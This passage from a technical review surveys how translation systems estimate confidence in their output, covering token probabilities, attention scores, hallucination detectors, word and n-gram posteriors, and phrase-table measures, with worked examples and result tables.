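| German–English | 68.2 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| English–Czech | 73.0 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Czech–English | 70.5 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 51.1 |

In every translation direction, the threshold scored slightly higher on one measure and the classifier on the other. For English to German, the two scores imply that the threshold flagged about 82% of the wrong tokens and 35% of the right ones, while the classifier flagged about 73% and 25%. The classifier missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and a stricter threshold might have done the same. When Knowles and Koehn removed the current token's probability from the classifier's inputs, its F1 on wrong tokens fell to 52.5 for English to German, not far above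 the 44.2 for random labels.

The two experiments suggest that how a model is trained matters more than whether it is statistical or neural. The Maxent models and the neural systems all learned to predict the next word from the source and the preceding words, and a few easily computed extra features added little to their probabilities. The Bayes model was assembled from separately trained parts, and its probability needed correction. Phrase-based SMT systems are also assembled this way, so the good result for Maxent2 does not carry over to them. The comparison is inexact because the experiments used different languages, features and measures. Knowles and Koehn also did little to tune their classifier, and a stronger one might have gained more.

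A more serious limit is that both experiments count a suggestion as right only if it matches a single reference translation. Knowles and Koehn give the example of a German sentence in which a speaker concedes that he is no expert. The system suggested "admit" where the reference had "confess", and this was one of 7 suggestions marked wrong out of the sentence's 16. The rule suits a typing tool, which, as Gandrabur and Foster explain, should match what a particular translator has in mind. But it also favours the native probability, because these systems learned to predict the next word that a human translator wrote, which is also what the label records.

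In both experiments, the system also continued from the human's words, so an early mistake could not make later wrong words look probable. That can happen when a system translates a whole sentence alone.

### Errors in complete translations

Tests on complete translations with human labels give a weaker result. Sarti and colleagues measured how well low token probability identified the tokens that people had edited or marked as errors in the output of the multilingual translation networks mBART-50 and NLLB and the large language model Aya23. The table gives average precision.

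| System that translated | Random | Token probability | Attention entropy | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| NLLB | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Aya23 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Token probability beat chance for all three systems but did much worse than XCOMET, a separate large model trained on human annotations to judge translations. Six editors corrected the NLLB texts, and when Sarti and colleagues used one editor's changes to predict those of the other five, the average precision was 0.28. A score of 0.23 is therefore about halfway between chance and the level of agreement between professional editors.

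Token probability was similarly weak in the tests by Marashian and colleagues. Its F1 on wrong tokens averaged 0.12 for both Aya23 and Llama 3, two to three times the random level. It worked best for Russian (0.19) and was barely better than chance for Japanese (0.02 for Aya23), where annotators had marked very few errors.

A language model can also state its confidence, which older translation systems could not do. Marashian and colleagues tried five prompts. One asked the model to list the doubtful parts of a translation, and the others asked it to rate each word or token, either with a number from 0 to 1 or on a six-step scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts did not tell the model that it was rating its own translation. On average, stated confidence worked about as well as probability, but results varied by model. Rating words on the six-step scale gave the best F1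 for Llama 3 (0.17) and the worst for Aya23 (0.10). Stated confidence had little or no correlation with token probabilities, so each method may catch errors that the other misses. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may rate their work more accurately.

Further training can strengthen the link between probability and quality. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, also describe the link as weak in existing systems. They trained large language models to make the probability of a whole translation correlate with its quality, using only 2,000 examples for each translation direction. The probability then indicated quality about as well as some leading quality estimation models, such as CometKiwi, and sometimes better. This fits the lesson of the typing experiments that a probability is informative about whatever its system learned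 to predict. Ordinary training rewards matching human text, which is not quite the same as being correct.

### Attention as a confidence signal

Attention weights give neural systems a kind of evidence about translation quality that was unavailable in SMT. For each output token, the weights over the source tokens add up to one. If they are concentrated on one or two source words, the network seems to be translating those words, but if they are scattered, the output token may have no clear basis in the source.

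Rikters and Fishel, in *Confidence through Attention*, turned this idea into a confidence score. Part of the score checks whether the translation covers the whole source. For a source sentence of J tokens, with αⱼᵢ as the weight between source token j and output token i, the coverage deviation penalty is

CDP = −(1/J) Σⱼ log(1 + (1 − Σᵢ αⱼᵢ)²)

The inner sum is the total attention that a source token receives. A total of 1 gives no penalty, while a total of 0.2 (a neglected word) gives a penalty of 0.49 and a total of 2.5 (an overused one) gives 1.18, before dividing by J. Two further penalties measure how widely the weights spread, using the entropy of each output token's weights over the source and of each source token's weights over the output. The confidence score is the sum of the three penalties, and values nearer zero are better.

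The score works as intended on clear cases. A system translated a Latvian sentence about 71 traffic accidents as a statement about the EU's "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue", and this translation scored −5.8. An acceptable translation, "he was a good man with a broad heart", scored −2.0.

However, the score did poorly when Rikters and Fishel compared it with human judgments. Volunteers rated two systems' translations side by side, for 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Where the ratings differed, the reported correlations imply that the version volunteers preferred also had the better score 54% of the time for English to Latvian, but only 42% of the time for Latvian to English, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that the score penalises good translations that do not follow the source word by word.

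Rikters and Fishel also used the score to choose between the two systems' translations. For English to Latvian, this raised BLEU from 13.8 for the better system to 14.8. For English to German, where one system was much weaker, it lowered BLEU from 22.4 to 20.2. They explain that a badly trained system can be more confident in a bad translation than a good system is in a decent one. Gandrabur and Foster had found the same problem when they compared native probabilities across models.

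Later work showed that the score can also be too high when an output closely resembles its source, for instance because the system has copied words instead of translating them. Such an output can have neat one-to-one attention weights. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) describes a case in which the confidence fell from 95.4% to 25.0% once the score included a penalty for similarity to the source.

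Yankovskaya and Fishel (2018), in *Low-Resource Translation Quality Estimation for Estonian*, got better results on technical texts. The attention score correlated at −0.67 with the number of edits needed in translations from German, and at −0.69 in translations from English. But they counted edits without dividing by sentence length. Long sentences need more edits and also let attention spread over more words, so length may account for part of the correlation. They also trained classifiers to separate sentences that needed few edits from those that needed many. On translations from German, classifiers that used attention did about as well as those that used 17 standard quality features, but they did somewhat worse on translations from English.

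The more recent tests by Sarti and colleagues, shown in the table above, give little support to using attention to find individual errors. The entropy of the attention weights performed close to chance for all three systems, and no better than chance for Aya23. Token probability did better on all three. Like most large language models, Aya23 has no separate attention to the source. Its attention weights cover the prompt, the source and the translation so far as one sequence, which makes them harder to interpret as links between source words and translated words.

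### When the most probable translation is empty

If probability were a reliable guide to quality, the most probable translation should be a good one. Researchers could not check this for a long time because there are too many possible translations to list. NMT systems usually find their output by beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and so may miss the most probable complete one.

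In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that always finds the system's most probable translation. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a translation becomes less probable as it grows. The program can therefore discard a partial translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. They applied this search to 2,169 sentences with an English–German system based on the Transformer, the standard design for neural translation networks.

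| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence symbol. In a larger and better system, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search gives good results partly because it fails to find these empty translations.

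An empty translation can be the most probable one mainly because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the translation gets longer. Suppose a system gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty translation is more probable if the system gives stopping immediately a probability of just 0.001. For a good 40-token translation, the probability falls to about 0.0000006, and the probability of stopping immediately would have to fall just as fast to stay below it. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) shows that it falls only moderately as the source gets longer. The paper studied another translation system and found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. Consistent with this effect of length, Stahlberg and Byrne found that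 the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

Even if a model has no errors, its single most probable output may be atypical. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. The most probable series of 50 tosses is all heads, but it has only about a 0.5% chance of occurring, so nearly every real series of that length contains some tails.

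SMT scores can correct for length with a constant for each word, but the plain NMT probability has no such term. Stahlberg and Byrne first tried banning translations shorter than a quarter of the source, but exact search then often chose translations only slightly longer than the limit. Dividing the log probability by the length worked better. On the part of the test set where they could run this search, it raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

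Empty translations do limited damage to confidence estimation, because beam search avoids them and a confidence score only has to rank the translations the system produces. In the made-up example, the average log probability per token ranks the two translations correctly, at −0.36 for the good one and −6.9 for the empty one.

Even among near-best translations of equal length, higher probability did not bring higher quality. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as those from beam search, it found more probable ones, but the BLEU score stayed at 37.0. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an English–German example in which the empty translation ranks first by probability and the best of the top ten ranks last.

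Large language models have the same weakness. *MAP's not dead yet* searched for three models' most probable responses to instructions, which were not specifically translation requests. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained on examples with full responses. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, concludes that larger scale has not removed the problem, and found that LLaMA's most probable responses can have other faults when they are not empty. Developers can still use beam search. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites recent evidence that it is the best method for translating with leading language models, and older findings that quality falls once the beam becomes too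 wide.

### Fluent translations detached from the source

Neural systems sometimes produce text that has little or nothing to do with the source, which researchers call a hallucination. This seems a hard case for the native probability, because a fluent English sentence might be probable simply as English. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguish three types:

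- In a fully detached hallucination, nothing comes from the source. A German sentence inviting guests to open their windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- A strongly detached hallucination keeps some link to the source. A complaint about the price of public transport in Stockholm became a statement that a hotel is in the centre of Stockholm.
- An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

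Earlier researchers had mostly provoked hallucinations by adding noise to the source or the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues instead looked for ones that occur naturally. They trained a German–English system and had it translate about 1.3 million clean, unseen sentences. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of the translations, chosen by taking the most suspicious ones from each of a range of detection methods. Of these, 60% were correct and 294 (9%) were hallucinations. The rest contained less serious errors.

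Average log probability per token was the best method for detecting hallucinations without a reference. It did about as well as COMET, a trained measure that compares the translation with a reference. COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple uncertainty measures. One attention measure, the share of source words that received almost no attention, came second, but log probability had already flagged most of what it found. Another flagged translations with attention concentrated on the end-of-sentence symbol, a pattern that researchers had widely associated with hallucinations, but nearly all of those translations were correct.

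The overall result hides large differences between the types. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports the following AUROC values for several detectors tested on the same translations.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
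| Share of source words ignored | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Unusual attention (Wass-Combo) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CometKiwi (trained on human ratings) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LaBSE (similarity of meaning) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Fully detached translations were the easiest type for log probability to detect, so the fear that they would look probable was mostly wrong for this system. Repetition was harder to detect, perhaps because each repeated phrase makes the next repetition more predictable and so raises the average log probability.

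Attention was also more useful here than for ordinary errors. Wass-Combo, a detector by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, first checks whether attention is unusually concentrated on a few source words. If not, it compares the distribution of attention with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length, and measures how much attention would have to move to make them match. It caught repetition much better than log probability did.

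An AUROC of 0.83 still means many false alarms. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, set the threshold on log probability to catch 90% of the hallucinations in the same collection. Only 14% of the flagged translations were hallucinations, hardly more than in the collection as a whole. For fully detached hallucinations alone, the figure was 31%. Many of the false alarms contained other errors, so some were still worth flagging. But earlier studies found hallucination rates of only 0.2% to 2% in ordinary use, where real hallucinations would be a much smaller share of the flagged translations.

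The collection may also overstate how well log probability detects hallucinations, because the researchers found candidates by running the detectors being tested. Any hallucination that none of the detectors flagged would be missing.

Dale and colleagues improved on log probability without using another model. They estimated how much each output token depended on the source rather than on the translation written so far, and averaged the result over the sentence. At the threshold that catches 90% of fully detached hallucinations, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached hallucinations, compared with 31% using log probability. For all types of hallucination together, there was no gain (12.5% against 13.9%). In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also built a detector from the contributions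 of individual tokens. It outperformed strong classifiers on human-annotated English–Chinese and German–English translations.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, compared log probability with a detector of false content in translations from Sinhala into English. They created false translations by changing names, numbers and other details in correct ones, and trained the detector to find the changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for log probability, and combining the two gave no improvement over the detector alone. They then ran the detector on the real output of eight translation systems. For the weakest systems, the translations it flagged tended to have low probabilities (a correlation of up to −0.44). For the NLLB systems, which had the fewest flagged translations, the correlation was only −0.10 to −0.13. Even so, 55% to 59% of the flagged NLLB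 translations were among the 30% of all translations to which the system gave the lowest probabilities, and the share was also 55% for the system with the most flagged translations. These counts contradict the paper's conclusion, drawn from the weaker correlation, that strong systems are mostly confident in the translations the detector still flags.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The detector was trained and tested on the same kinds of artificial error, and the researchers summed the log probabilities without dividing by length, which penalises long sentences. Nobody labelled the real translations, so some of the high-probability ones that the detector flagged may have been correct. In the German–English study, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested an earlier detector trained on artificial errors, and most of the translations it flagged were correct.

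For large language models, the evidence is less direct. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used hallucinated translations as training examples of what to avoid. It found them with BLASER 2.0-QE, a separate model that rates how similar the source and translation are in meaning, instead of the language model's own probability. That choice fits the strong results of LaBSE, which also compares meanings, but it does not show whether probability would have worked.

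Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) offer some evidence in *HALT* that a system's own probabilities might separate good output from bad, although they studied factual and logical errors in general text. They recorded the 20 highest log probabilities at each step of a language model's output and trained a small network to detect errors from the sequence. The network matched or beat a fine-tuned text classifier about 30 times its size, and the method worked for eight families of language models. Averaging the probabilities over the whole output would lose their order, including any sudden drop where the text goes wrong.

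## Adding up probability over alternative translations in statistical systems

Since SMT scores do not divide neatly among words, early researchers relied on the word posterior probability, the share of probability held by the hypotheses that contain a word. Ueffing and colleagues tested it on translations in 2003, and Ueffing and Ney later compared several versions of it. For a word e and a source sentence f, it is

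p(e | f) = Σ_{h contains e} p(h, f) / Σ_h p(h, f)

Here h runs over the hypotheses in an N-best list or word graph, and p(h, f) is the system's score for h, adjusted by the tuned global exponent. Hypotheses that the search discarded have zero probability.

The posterior measures agreement among hypotheses. Like entropy, it misleads when the hypotheses share an error, such as "theft" for *vol* in a passage about planes, and when good synonyms split the probability. The method works only if a system's mistakes tend to vary more between hypotheses than its correct choices do.

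### When a hypothesis contains a word

The same word can turn up in different places in different hypotheses, because translations vary in length and word order. Ueffing and Ney compared four rules for deciding whether a hypothesis contains a given word of the output:

- Fixed position: the hypothesis must have the word in exactly the same position, counting from the start of the sentence.
- Window: the word may be a few positions earlier or later.
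- Alignment: a program aligns the output with the hypothesis in the same way as for WER labels, and the hypothesis counts if this pairs the word with itself.
- Count: position does not matter, but as with PER labels, a second copy of a word in the output needs a second copy in the hypothesis.

Suppose a system translates the German sentence *Wir können das machen*, and its N-best list has four hypotheses: "we can do that" with probability 0.4, "we can make that" with 0.3, "we could do that" with 0.2, and "that we can do" with 0.1. The words of the top hypothesis get these posteriors:

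| Word | Fixed position | Window of ±1 | Alignment | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| can | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| do | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| that | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only the first two hypotheses have "can" in second position, so the fixed-position rule gives it 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The last hypothesis has "can" one place later. The alignment rule deletes "that" from the end of the sentence and inserts it at the start, which leaves "we can do" matched. This raises "can" to 0.8 and "do" from 0.6 to 0.7. Only the count rule gives "that" full credit, although a window of ±3 would too.

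Although "do" is correct, it has the lowest posterior under every rule because "make" competes with it. The window rule adds up the posteriors for neighbouring positions, so a hypothesis with "the" twice inside the window counts twice, and the total can exceed 1.

In 2003, Ueffing and colleagues tried another solution to the position problem, matching words by their source. Under this rule, a hypothesis counts toward a word's confidence if it contains the same word as a translation of the same source words. They give the example of *was hast du gesagt?*, which a system might translate as "what did you say?" or "what did you just say?". The extra "just" moves the question mark one place to the right, so the fixed-position rule misses the match, but the source rule finds it because both question marks translate the German one. In tests on 12 translation directions, this rule had the lowest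 confidence error rate (CER) in six. It requires a system that records which source words each output word translates, and it can't score words that translate nothing, such as "just", so the researchers gave those a confidence of 1.

### Summing over a word graph

An N-best list makes the sum easy but covers few of the possible translations. Two options for each of 20 words combine into more than a million hypotheses, but a word graph can store all of them with 40 edges (links that each carry a word and a score). The forward–backward algorithm, a standard method from speech recognition, computes the fixed-position posteriors on such a graph without listing the paths.

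The four hypotheses above fit into a simplified graph. After "we", the graph branches into "can" and "could". "Can" leads to "do" or "make", "could" leads only to "do", and all three branches rejoin before a final "that". A separate path contains "that we can do", with edge scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows the other edges.

| Edge | Position | Own score | Incoming total | Outgoing total | Product | Share |
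|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| can | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| could | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| do (after "can") | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| make | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| do (after "could") | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| that | 4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A path's score is the product of its edge scores, so the four hypotheses score 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, for a total of 0.20. Dividing each score by this total gives the probabilities in the example.

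The forward pass runs from left to right and uses earlier totals to compute each edge's incoming total, which is the combined score of all partial paths that lead to it. For the final "that", the algorithm multiplies the incoming total of each of the three edges just before it by that edge's score and adds the results, which gives 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.36. The backward pass runs from right to left and computes each edge's outgoing total, which is the combined score of all the ways to finish the sentence after it. After "can", these are "do that" (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20) and "make that" (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), so the outgoing total is 0.35.

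Multiplying the two totals by the edge's score gives the combined score of all complete paths through that edge. For "can" this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.14, and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.7, as in the N-best calculation. If several edges carry the same word in the same position, the algorithm adds their shares, so "do" in third position gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. In a real graph, paths of different lengths can meet at the same point, so the algorithm keeps separate totals for each position.

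The window rule needs only one more sum, over neighbouring positions. The alignment and count rules are harder to apply to a graph, because they depend on the whole hypothesis and each edge holds only local information. Ueffing and Ney knew of no efficient method for either rule and applied both to lists of 10,000 or 15,000 hypotheses.

### Matching the rule to the label

Bayesian decision theory explains why different rules suit different kinds of label. Under this theory, the best output is the one with the lowest expected loss, called the Bayes risk. In translation, we can treat the unknown reference as a random draw from the system's hypotheses, each with its own probability. If any difference from the reference counts as a complete failure, the best output is the most probable hypothesis, which SMT search looks for. If the loss is instead the number of wrong words, the expected loss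 can be split word by word.

In the example, the output "we can do that" has no wrong words if the first hypothesis is the reference. With WER labels, it has one wrong word if the reference is any of the other three, so the expected number of wrong words is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Subtracting each word's alignment posterior from 1 and adding up the results also gives 0.6. With PER labels, the output also has no wrong words if the reference is "that we can do", so the expected number is 0.5, which matches the count posteriors. The full Bayes risk also includes terms for sentence length and, with WER, missing words.

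The alignment posterior is therefore the system's estimate of the chance that a word will be labeled "correct" under WER, and the count posterior is the equivalent for PER. If the system's probabilities are reasonable, each posterior should do best on its own labels. This pattern appeared in the Parliament speeches, and Ueffing and Ney found it again on 984 sentences from technical manuals, which a phrase-based system translated from French into English.

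| Measure | Source of hypotheses | CER, WER labels | AUROC, WER labels | CER, PER labels | AUROC, PER labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (all words tagged correct) | none | 42.2% | – | 34.2% | – |
| Fixed position | N-best list | 39.7% | 0.662 | 33.3% | 0.662 |
| Fixed position | word graph | 38.6% | 0.705 | 33.1% | 0.676 |
| Window of ±3 | N-best list | 31.6% | 0.707 | 28.3% | 0.734 |
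| Window of ±3 | word graph | 31.1% | 0.724 | 27.3% | 0.754 |
| Alignment | N-best list | 31.3% | 0.726 | 28.1% | 0.748 |
| Count | N-best list | 31.9% | 0.716 | 27.0% | 0.765 |

The fixed-position rule hardly improved on the baseline, since a single extra word early in a hypothesis shifts every word after it. With WER labels, each of the three looser rules removed about a quarter of the tagging errors. The choice among those three mattered much less, since their CERs are within one percentage point of each other and Ueffing and Ney give a margin of ±2.3 points for the baseline. The alignment rule's AUROC on WER labels is also only 0.010 higher than the count rule's. On Chinese news translated into English, the difference was clearer with PER labels, where the count rule had an AUROC of 0.720 and the alignment rule 0.675.

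How well these sums work depends on the scale of the probabilities. In the 2003 experiments, Ueffing and colleagues compared the alignment posterior with two cruder measures that ignore the scores: the share of hypotheses in the N-best list that contain the word, and a version of that share that gives more weight to hypotheses ranked near the top. For French to English, the baseline CER was 32.3%. The probability-weighted sum left it at 32.3%, while the simple share lowered it to 28.1% and the rank weighting to 27.3%. In 10 of the 12 translation directions, the probability-weighted sum improved on the baseline by no more than 0.1 points.

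Ueffing and colleagues attributed the poor result to shifts in word position, but the two cruder measures used the same alignment and worked. More likely, the top hypothesis held nearly all the probability, which would give every word in it a posterior close to 1. In 2003 they had tuned only the language model weight for confidence estimation. The 2007 experiments added the global exponent, and the same kind of sum then became one of the best measures.

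### Measures that need no access to the system

Word posteriors computed in this way require an N-best list or word graph, which many translation systems do not provide. Ueffing and Ney (2005), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation using Phrase-Based Translation Models*, therefore proposed a direct measure that needs only the source sentence, the translation and a phrase table. A program looks up every run of source words, up to a maximum length, and collects all the translations that the table lists for it. The support for a target word e is

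Q(e, f) = Σ LM(E) · PM(F, E)

The sum runs over all phrase pairs (F, E) in which F occurs in the source sentence and E contains e. PM is the phrase pair's translation score, and LM is the language model's score for the words inside the target phrase. Dividing Q(e, f) by the total for all target words turns it into a probability. For *Wir können das machen*, the sum for "can" might include *können* translated as "can", *wir können* as "we can" and *können das machen* as "can do that". The probability does not depend on the word's position or on the rest of the translation.

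Ueffing and Ney tuned the weights inside these scores to minimise the CER rather than reusing the weights that gave the best translations. Leaving out the language model barely affected the CER, changing it by at most 0.3 points in four tests, probably because the model only covered words within a phrase.

A still simpler direct measure uses IBM model 1, an early translation model that gives each pair of words a translation probability without considering context or word order. A target word's confidence is its highest translation probability given any source word, or given an "empty" word that accounts for target words with no counterpart. Blatz and colleagues had averaged over the source words, but Ueffing and Ney found that the largest value dominated the average. Since the model ignores context, "theft" can get a high score whenever *vol* appears in the source, whatever the passage is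 about.

On the French–English manuals with WER labels, the phrase-based measure (CER 30.6%, AUROC 0.744) did slightly better than any of the posteriors. IBM model 1 had an AUROC of only 0.670. Its CER is uncertain because the 2007 article reports both 39.2% and 35.6% for the same output. The AUROCs reported with these two figures are nearly identical, so a different tagging threshold may explain the gap.

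The translation system and the phrase-based measure used the same kind of model, which might have given the measure an unfair advantage. Ueffing and Ney therefore tested the measure on translations of the manuals into English by two other systems, the alignment template system, which is also phrase-based SMT, and Systran, a rule-based commercial system. The table uses WER labels.

| System and source language | Baseline CER | CER, IBM model 1 | CER, phrase-based | AUROC, phrase-based |
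|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment templates, French | 42.5% | 34.1% | 30.2% | 0.730 |
| Alignment templates, Spanish | 20.8% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 0.760 |
| Alignment templates, German | 49.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 0.791 |
| Systran, French | 32.8% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 0.832 |
| Systran, Spanish | 43.7% | 21.7% | 17.3% | 0.875 |
| Systran, German | 37.4% | 23.6% | 24.3% | 0.814 |

The measure worked at least as well on these translations. Its CER for Systran's translations from Spanish was 60% below the baseline. For Systran, the baseline tags every word as incorrect, because most words were wrong under this rule. The phrase-based measure beat IBM model 1 everywhere except on Systran's translations from German. The 2005 paper had reported a clear win there too, but it listed IBM model 1's CER as 31.9%, while the later article lists it as 23.6%.

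The AUROC values for Systran may be high partly because its errors are easier to detect. Ueffing and Ney attribute Systran's poor results to the specialised terminology of the manuals, which the statistical systems had learned from similar texts. The phrase table came from those texts as well. If Systran chose a general word where the manuals use a technical one, that word would have little or no support in the table, and the reference would probably not contain it either. The measure could then detect many errors just by recognising unfamiliar vocabulary. SMT systems trained on the same manuals rarely make that kind of mistake.

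### Where the phrase-based measure lost its lead

Ueffing and Ney also tested the measures on European Parliament speeches and Chinese news, which cover a much wider range of topics. The table compares AUROC values for translations by their phrase-based system. It uses the alignment version of the posterior for WER labels and the count version for PER labels.

| Text | Labels | Posterior from N-best list | Phrase-based measure | IBM model 1 |
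|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals, French–English | WER | 0.726 | 0.744 | 0.670 |
| Manuals, French–English | PER | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| Speeches, Spanish–English | WER | 0.754 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Speeches, Spanish–English | PER | 0.783 | 0.709 | 0.725 |
| News, Chinese–English | WER | 0.674 | 0.667 | 0.580 |
| News, Chinese–English | PER | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.599 |

On the manuals, the phrase-based measure did best only with WER labels. On the speeches, it fell well behind the posteriors and even slightly behind IBM model 1, and on the news it was about level with the posteriors. Ueffing and Ney report that their phrase models captured the speeches less well than the manuals. Manuals repeat the same terms and sentence patterns, so a phrase table usually contains the right translation in a familiar context. In open-domain text, a word is more likely to have several plausible translations,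 and choosing between them requires the rest of the sentence. The posteriors take the whole sentence into account because they are computed from complete hypotheses.

The two kinds of measure use different evidence, so combining them might help. Ueffing and Ney multiplied the three best measures for each test, each raised to a power tuned to minimise the CER. For WER labels, these were the alignment posterior, the window posterior and the phrase-based measure. On the French–English manuals, the combination lowered the CER from 30.6% to 29.5% and raised the AUROC from 0.744 to 0.755. The largest improvements over the best single measure were 1.8 points of CER and 0.044 of AUROC, both on the Chinese news. On the speeches, the CER stayed at 25.7% with WER labels. With PER labels, it fell from 21.2% to 20.1%, but tuning for correct decisions at a single threshold made the overall ranking worse,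 lowering the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.769.

Direct measures do not have to come from a translation model. Raybaud, Lavecchia and colleagues (2009), in *New Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, used mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

MI(x, y) = p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. One measure averages the mutual information between a translated word and the other words of the translation, so a word from an unrelated subject gets a low score. A second measure averages it over the words of the source sentence instead. This second measure worked best when limited to the nine source positions around the corresponding place, because words and their translations tend to come in roughly the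 same order in English and French. Limiting the distance did not help the first measure, since related words within a translation can be far apart.

Raybaud and colleagues tested these measures on 819 French sentences produced by an SMT system, whose words they had labelled by hand. A combination of mutual information measures had a CER of 25.1%, and the harmonic mean of its correct acceptance and correct rejection rates was 0.708. Random scores would give a harmonic mean of at most 0.5 on average, so word associations alone help identify errors.

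### From words to n-grams

Every word in a sequence can have a high posterior even when no good hypothesis contains the whole sequence. Researchers therefore extended the method to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In *N-Gram Posterior Probabilities for Statistical Machine Translation*, Zens and Ney (2006) start from the expected count of an n-gram. They multiply the number of times it occurs in each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability, then add up the results.

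In the four-hypothesis example, "we can" has an expected count of 0.8, "do that" has 0.6 and "can do" has 0.5. The words "can" and "do" each appear in hypotheses that hold at least 70% of the probability, but they appear next to each other in hypotheses that hold only half of it. By n-gram count, this pair is the least certain part of the sentence.

Zens and Ney then divide by the total expected count of all n-grams of the same length. Each hypothesis in the example contains three two-word sequences, so "we can" gets 0.8/3, or about 0.27. This is the chance of drawing "we can" when picking a random two-word sequence from a random hypothesis, not the chance that the translation contains it. They used these values to choose between hypotheses on Chinese–English news. Single-word posteriors left the BLEU score unchanged on all four evaluation sets, while adding sequences of up to four words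 raised it by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

When a word repeats, its expected count can exceed the probability that it occurs. If every hypothesis contains "the" twice, the word's expected count is 2, but its probability of occurring is 1. Blackwood, de Gispert and Byrne (2010), in *Efficient Path Counting Transducers for Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding of Statistical Machine Translation*, instead computed the share of probability on paths that contain an n-gram at least once. For single words, this is the same as the count rule applied to a word's first occurrence, which Ueffing and Ney had been unable to compute efficiently on a word graph.

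The method converts the word graph into one whose edges carry whole n-grams. It counts only the last occurrence of each n-gram on a path, so no path is counted twice for the same n-gram. A modified forward pass adds up the probabilities for all n-grams of the same length at once.

Blackwood and colleagues compared these values by using them to choose Arabic–English translations with a low Bayes risk. The system's most probable translations had a BLEU score of 54.2 on the development set. Using at-least-once probabilities raised the score to 55.0, but using expected counts lowered it to 52.6. Correcting the counts for single words alone brought it back up to 54.8, so repeated words had caused most of the drop.

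N-gram posteriors are also useful as confidence scores. *Fluency Constraints for Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding of Statistical Machine Translation Lattices* (Blackwood, de Gispert and Byrne, 2010) took 2,075 sentences translated from Arabic and checked which n-grams also occurred in at least one human reference. At every length from one to four words, the share found in a reference rose with the posterior. An average sentence contained about three four-word sequences with a posterior above 0.9, enough to identify stretches that a system could keep while it searched for better wording elsewhere.

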